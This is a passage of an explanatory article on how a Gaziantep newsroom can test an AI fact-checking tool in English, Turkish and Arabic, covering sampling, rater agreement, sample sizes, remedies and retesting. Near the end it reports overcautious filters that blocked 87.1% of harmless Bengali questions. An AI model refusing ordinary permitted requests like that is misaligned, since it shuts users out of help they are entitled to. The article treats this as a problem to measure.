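The Gaziantep newsroom therefore builds its own test from posts it received in the past few weeks. It samples them at random, because the posts staff remember are likely to be unusual, and keeps the spelling mistakes, slang and mixed languages. Fact-checkers don't tidy up the claims, because a model may be able to guess the verdict from a fact-checker's phrasing. The sample needs true claims and claims that no document can settle. If it has too few of either, the newsroom adds more and reports the results for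 each verdict separately.

Each Arabic post also gets a dialect label, because even data written by native speakers may not represent a newsroom's readers. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, a collection of 12,000 prompts written by 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, about two-thirds of them from Egypt. A tool that did well on AraSafe could still work poorly for Syrian readers in Gaziantep.

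Posts originally written in each language show how often the tool fails in real use, but not whether it fails because of the language or because the claims are harder. To find out, the newsroom prepares a parallel set of 100 claims, each with the same content and evidence in all three languages. Staff write about a third of the claims first in each language, so that no language's set consists only of translations. A bilingual colleague checks that names, numbers and words such as "reportedly" match across versions.

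Mozilla.ai's study of automatic graders, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, used a small set of matching questions in English and Farsi. One question was how many days an Iranian in Milan had to appeal after a rejected asylum claim. The three models gave figures of around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers didn't always agree. The law doesn't change with the language of the question, so the inconsistency is a fault in the tool. Someone without legal expertise could notice it, but would need an expert's help to find the correct deadline.

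### Two readers for each language

Two speakers of each language label every answer. They work separately and don't know which tool or version produced each answer. They research each post before seeing the tool's verdict, since a fluent explanation could influence them. A third person settles disagreements.

Two people can agree on most labels even when they rarely agree about errors. Suppose they label 430 answers. Both find a serious error in 30, only the first finds one in 15, only the second finds one in 13, and both accept the remaining 372. They agree on 402 answers, or 93%. But the first flagged 10.5% of the answers and the second 10%, so they would have agreed on about 82% even if each had flagged the same number of answers at random.

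Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.935 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) = 0.65

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. A result of 0.65 is usable, although the third person still has to settle 28 answers.

A low kappa often means that the definitions are unclear. When Mustafa and Wu checked their own ratings of the 37 benchmarks, the two raters gave the same score in only 51% of cases, and a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.43. They went back to the source papers, changed 18 of the 48 disputed scores and rewrote the definitions that caused the most trouble. The newsroom can find such problems sooner by having both readers label 50 practice answers and discuss their differences before the real test.

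### How many answers to check

The newsroom wants to be able to tell a language with a 5% error rate from one with a 10% error rate. For two languages with true error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the languages were really equal, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With rates of 5% and 10%, the calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 answers per language. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 5% versus 7%, would require about 2,200 answers per language.

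A small test can make a system look more reliable than it is. If a newsroom checks 100 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 3%, because a system with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 answers in a row right. Ruling out a rate above 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 answers without an error.

Testing a system on 50 items per group may reveal a large difference in accuracy, but the sample is too small to confirm a modest one. Toktay (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Language Models Perform Fact-Checking?*, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 50 claims about Turkey from Teyit and 50 about America and Europe from the American site PolitiFact. Gemini was right on 76% of the Turkish claims and 66% of the Western ones. The 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it doesn't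 show that Gemini is better on Turkish news. Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on the Turkish claims, 38 correct answers against 27, is less likely to be due to chance. The abstract also gives ChatGPT's 27 out of 50 as 52% in one place and 54% in another, an error that a second person checking the arithmetic could catch.

The full test is expensive. If each answer takes 15 minutes to check, 430 answers take one person about 108 hours. Two people in each of three languages would need 645 hours in total. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its test material for 28 languages. At those rates, the checking would cost the newsroom about $12,000 to $35,000.

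The newsroom can avoid some of this work by starting with 100 answers per language. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain 11 or more errors only about 1% of the time, so a tool that makes that many should go back for correction before anyone checks the other answers. The newsroom can also have the second person label only a random third of the answers, as Mustafa and Wu did with their own ratings, although the first reader's mistakes are then more likely to go unnoticed.

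### Reading the results

Suppose the newsroom keeps adding posts until the tool has answered 430 in each language, where an answer means a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". These invented results count each faulty answer once, under its most serious error:

| | English | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts submitted | 506 | 597 | 672 |
| Certainty rate | 85% | 72% | 64% |
| Answers with a serious error | 21 (4.9%) | 34 (7.9%) | 56 (13.0%) |
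| Wrong verdict | 10 | 11 | 27 |
| Lost or wrong attribution | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong name, number or date | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Wrong language | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Among the Arabic answers, 24 of the 300 to posts in Modern Standard Arabic have serious errors (8.0%), as do 32 of the 130 to posts in Syrian dialect (24.6%). The error rate across all three languages is 8.6%, and an editor who saw only that figure wouldn't know that the rate for Syrian posts is so much higher.

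English only just meets the limit, since its true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The difference between English and Turkish could be due to chance, but the differences between English and Arabic and between standard Arabic and Syrian dialect are too large for that.

The parallel set helps to show whether the tool does worse in Arabic only because the Arabic claims are harder. Suppose that, of the 100 shared claims, the tool gets 14 wrong only in Arabic and 4 wrong only in English. The other 82 have the same result in both languages and can be set aside. If language made no difference, the 18 should divide about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. Harder claims therefore can't be the whole explanation for the tool's problems in Arabic.

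### Matching the remedy to the fault

Before changing anything, the newsroom has to find the step that failed. For each wrong verdict, a staff member gives the tool the right documents by hand and runs it again. If the verdict is now correct, the search was at fault, but if it's still wrong, a better search won't help.

These are the main remedies, with rough costs for the invented newsroom:

| Fault | Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
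|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | Search a list of local sources | Studies trace errors to missing local evidence, but few test this remedy | Several days to set up, then regular upkeep |
| Lost attribution | Name the speaker and link each sentence to its source | Many recorded failures, little measurement of the remedy | Longer answers |
| Wrong names and numbers | Glossary and automatic comparison with the source | Many recorded failures, little measurement of the remedy | A few hours a week |
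| Overconfident verdicts | A separate threshold for each language | Tests show that cautious models can be more accurate but answer less | More posts for staff to check |
| Wrong language | Language check and one retry | Tests have counted the fault, and the remedy is easy to verify | Almost nothing |

For retrieval, the newsroom lists sites that a general search may miss or rank low, such as district councils, the water utility, the governor's office and local papers in Turkish and Arabic. The tool searches these first, in the language of the likely source, so it searches in Turkish when a Syrian reader asks about a Turkish council notice. The evidence that this works is indirect, mainly that many of the errors Huang and colleagues examined stemmed from missing local evidence. The list won't help if the council never published anything, and someone has to remove dead links.

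To address lost attribution, the instructions require the tool to name whoever made each disputed statement and to link every sentence of its answer to a specific sentence in the source, not just to the page. The BBC and EBU's toolkit has a separate category for sources that don't contain the claim they are supposed to support. With sentence-level links, an editor can compare two sentences instead of searching through a 900-word article. A simple program can also check that any words in quotation marks appear in the source. This check wouldn't catch a wrong inference, but it would have caught ChatGPT quoting Justin Trudeau as saying "stupid trade war" when he actually said "It's a very stupid thing to do".

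A glossary lists people, places and institutions in all three languages. Aleppo is *Halep* in Turkish and *Ḥalab* in Arabic, and a tool that has only one of these names may miss a document or treat one city as two. The glossary can also record that a particular *başkan* is a mayor. An automatic comparison with the glossary should allow for Turkish suffixes and Arabic prefixes, or it will report many correct names as missing. It should only warn the editor, because automatic replacement could change a person's name from Halep to Aleppo.

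To correct for overconfidence, the newsroom needs a separate threshold for each language. If the tool gives each verdict a confidence score, the newsroom uses practice posts to find the lowest threshold that keeps serious errors to 5% or less of the answers given. In Arabic, a higher threshold might reduce the number of answers from 430 to 240, with 10 serious errors (4.2%). Staff would then have to check another 190 posts by hand, which would take about 48 hours at 15 minutes each. The newsroom has to confirm the new threshold on fresh posts, because it chose the threshold to fit the practice posts.

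Telling a model to be careful does not reliably work. In tests by Qazi and colleagues, a small 2023 model gave far more verdicts when its instructions demanded absolute certainty. If a tool has no useful confidence score, the newsroom can ask it about each post five times and accept a verdict only if at least four answers agree. This costs five times as much to run, and the model can still repeat the same wrong answer.

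The instructions should also define clearly when to abstain. When a user asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found nothing about this on a Georgian broadcaster's site and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The correct label was "not enough evidence". The instructions should include an example like this in each language.

Answering in the wrong language is the easiest fault to fix. A program identifies the language of the answer, reruns the tool if the language is wrong, and passes the post to a person if the second attempt fails. This would have caught many of the 290 explanations in Açıl's Turkish test that weren't in Turkish.

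### What editor review can catch

An editor's review is the last safeguard, and the newsroom needs to test it too. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, for which 20 media managers explained how they are reshaping their work around AI, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure. In Gaziantep, reviewing 60 answers a day at four minutes each would take four hours, and an editor who has just approved 30 good answers may read the next one less closely.

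The newsroom can measure how many errors its editor catches by secretly placing 20 answers with known errors in the editor's queue, then removing any the editor approves before they are published. If the editor catches 14, or 70%, a tool with a 13% error rate would still leave serious errors in about 3.9% of published answers. With only 20 planted errors, the editor's true catch rate could be from about 48% to 85%, so between 2% and 7% of published answers could contain serious errors. Because this estimate is so imprecise, the newsroom applies its limit to the tool's error rate before review.

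### When to withhold a language

The newsroom shouldn't offer the tool in a language if the error rate stays above the limit after correction, if the two readers can't agree on what counts as an error, or if nobody who reads the language can review its answers every day. A single type of error, such as repeatedly naming the wrong person in a criminal case, can also be reason enough not to offer it.

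The newsroom can switch the system off for some varieties of Arabic and keep it for others. The true error rate for Syrian dialect is probably between 18% and 33%, far above the limit, so those posts go straight to staff. Posts in standard Arabic can continue as a trial once corrections have brought the error rate down. The newsroom can also keep a simpler function for Syrian posts, such as suggesting existing fact-checks for a person to compare, if it tests that function separately.

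If the system withholds answers, Syrian readers will wait longer for them. Too much caution can shut out a language almost completely. Mustafa and Wu describe a test of filters that block text a model scores as statistically unusual, because such text may be an attack. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali. The newsroom should therefore report how many posts in each language go unanswered and how long readers wait, as well as the error rate.

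### Retesting after an update

A supplier can change the model without changing the product's name. Amy Mitchell, director of the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, writes in her note to Dungee's briefing that it is still an open question how to adjust evaluations as models change.

Full Fact's daily testing of leading AI models offers a practical model for newsrooms. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that the charity asks the models the same questions every day and assesses the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Consistency means giving materially the same answer over time and however the question is worded. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the project's first report, covers 22 questions over ten weeks. Staff assessed the answers by hand. Many were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and several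 models gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Testing on a single day could have missed some of the inconsistent answers.

The Gaziantep newsroom can run 20 fixed questions in each language every day, including several whose answers change, such as the reservoir's level. Twenty questions are too few to measure an error rate, but they can reveal a sudden failure. A change to the search list, the glossary or the instructions also counts as an update.

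Before adopting a new model, the newsroom runs the old and new versions on the same posts with the same saved evidence. Software can score the new verdicts because the correct ones haven't changed, but people have to read the new summaries because the old labels apply only to the old text. Suppose the new version corrects 20 Arabic answers but gets 12 wrong that the old version got right. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so the newsroom can't yet conclude that the update is better. It should also check whether the 12 new errors share a fault, such as a lost "not".

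The newsroom keeps its test posts private so that no model can train on them. Each month it adds about 50 recent posts per language and retires the oldest. If it uses an LLM judge between full tests, it has to remeasure the judge's errors after an update.

### What Arabic and Turkish fact-checkers have done

In the largest documented trial in Arabic, more than 25 members of the Arab Fact-Checking Network used Full Fact's tools between 2023 and 2025 to find claims worth checking in speeches and broadcasts. Local fact-checkers reviewed output in standard Arabic and regional dialects to help adapt the tools. According to Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026), 13 of the 15 organisations that completed a survey said the tools significantly sped up their work. Twelve said they could now check speeches live, including seven that hadn't been able to before.

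These are users' reports of time saved, published by the organisation that supplied the tools. They don't show how many claims the tools missed or misread, or whether the tools did worse in some dialects than in others. The trial's clearest failure came in 2025, when Google cut its funding and the network's members lost access to the tools. The director of Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, which leads the network, said that fact-checkers had gone back to slow manual methods. A newsroom that depends on a donated tool should keep its source lists, glossary and test posts in a form that works with other tools.

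Smaller organisations have had trouble getting their tools to work well in Arabic. DW Akademie's *AI in the Middle East* describes how Kashif, in Ramallah, built a chatbot that gives readers only information the team has verified. The team needed more than six months to get the bot to handle that material properly, and struggled to find a supplier because most didn't focus on Arabic. Restricting the sources is a sensible safeguard, but it means the bot can give readers little information about a new rumour.

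Sawab, a Lebanese fact-checking group with 14 part-time members, uses a bot for research and editorial tasks. Its staff mostly write their instructions in English because the bot makes more mistakes in Arabic. The bot also has little information about small communities and villages, and it confidently makes up answers when it lacks the information. Co-founder Youssef Al-Amin says the bot is "not a fact-checker". The group keeps it in a supporting role, and the team gives it precise instructions and reliable sources.

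Fatabyyano is instead training its own tool, TrendCheck.AI, on ten years of its fact-checks. The collection is valuable, but the results from Turkish training data are a reason to test the tool on readers' original posts, with and without evidence.

The DALIL platform monitors Arabic text online and groups misleading claims by theme. EU Neighbours South's *AI-driven platform launched to accelerate Arabic language fact-checking* reports that eight fact-checking organisations would spend a year helping to train the system before others could use it. Organisations that cooperate like this could also share the cost of a test set, which few could afford alone. Each would still have to add posts from its own readers, because a test set built in Beirut may contain little of the dialect or local news that matters in Gaziantep.

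The most detailed public tests for Turkish come from universities, including tests by Toktay, Açıl, and Cekinel and colleagues. Newsrooms can reuse their data and methods, but the tests don't show how editors catch errors in daily work. A Turkish newsroom could fill that gap by publishing its own results, including the errors its editors missed.
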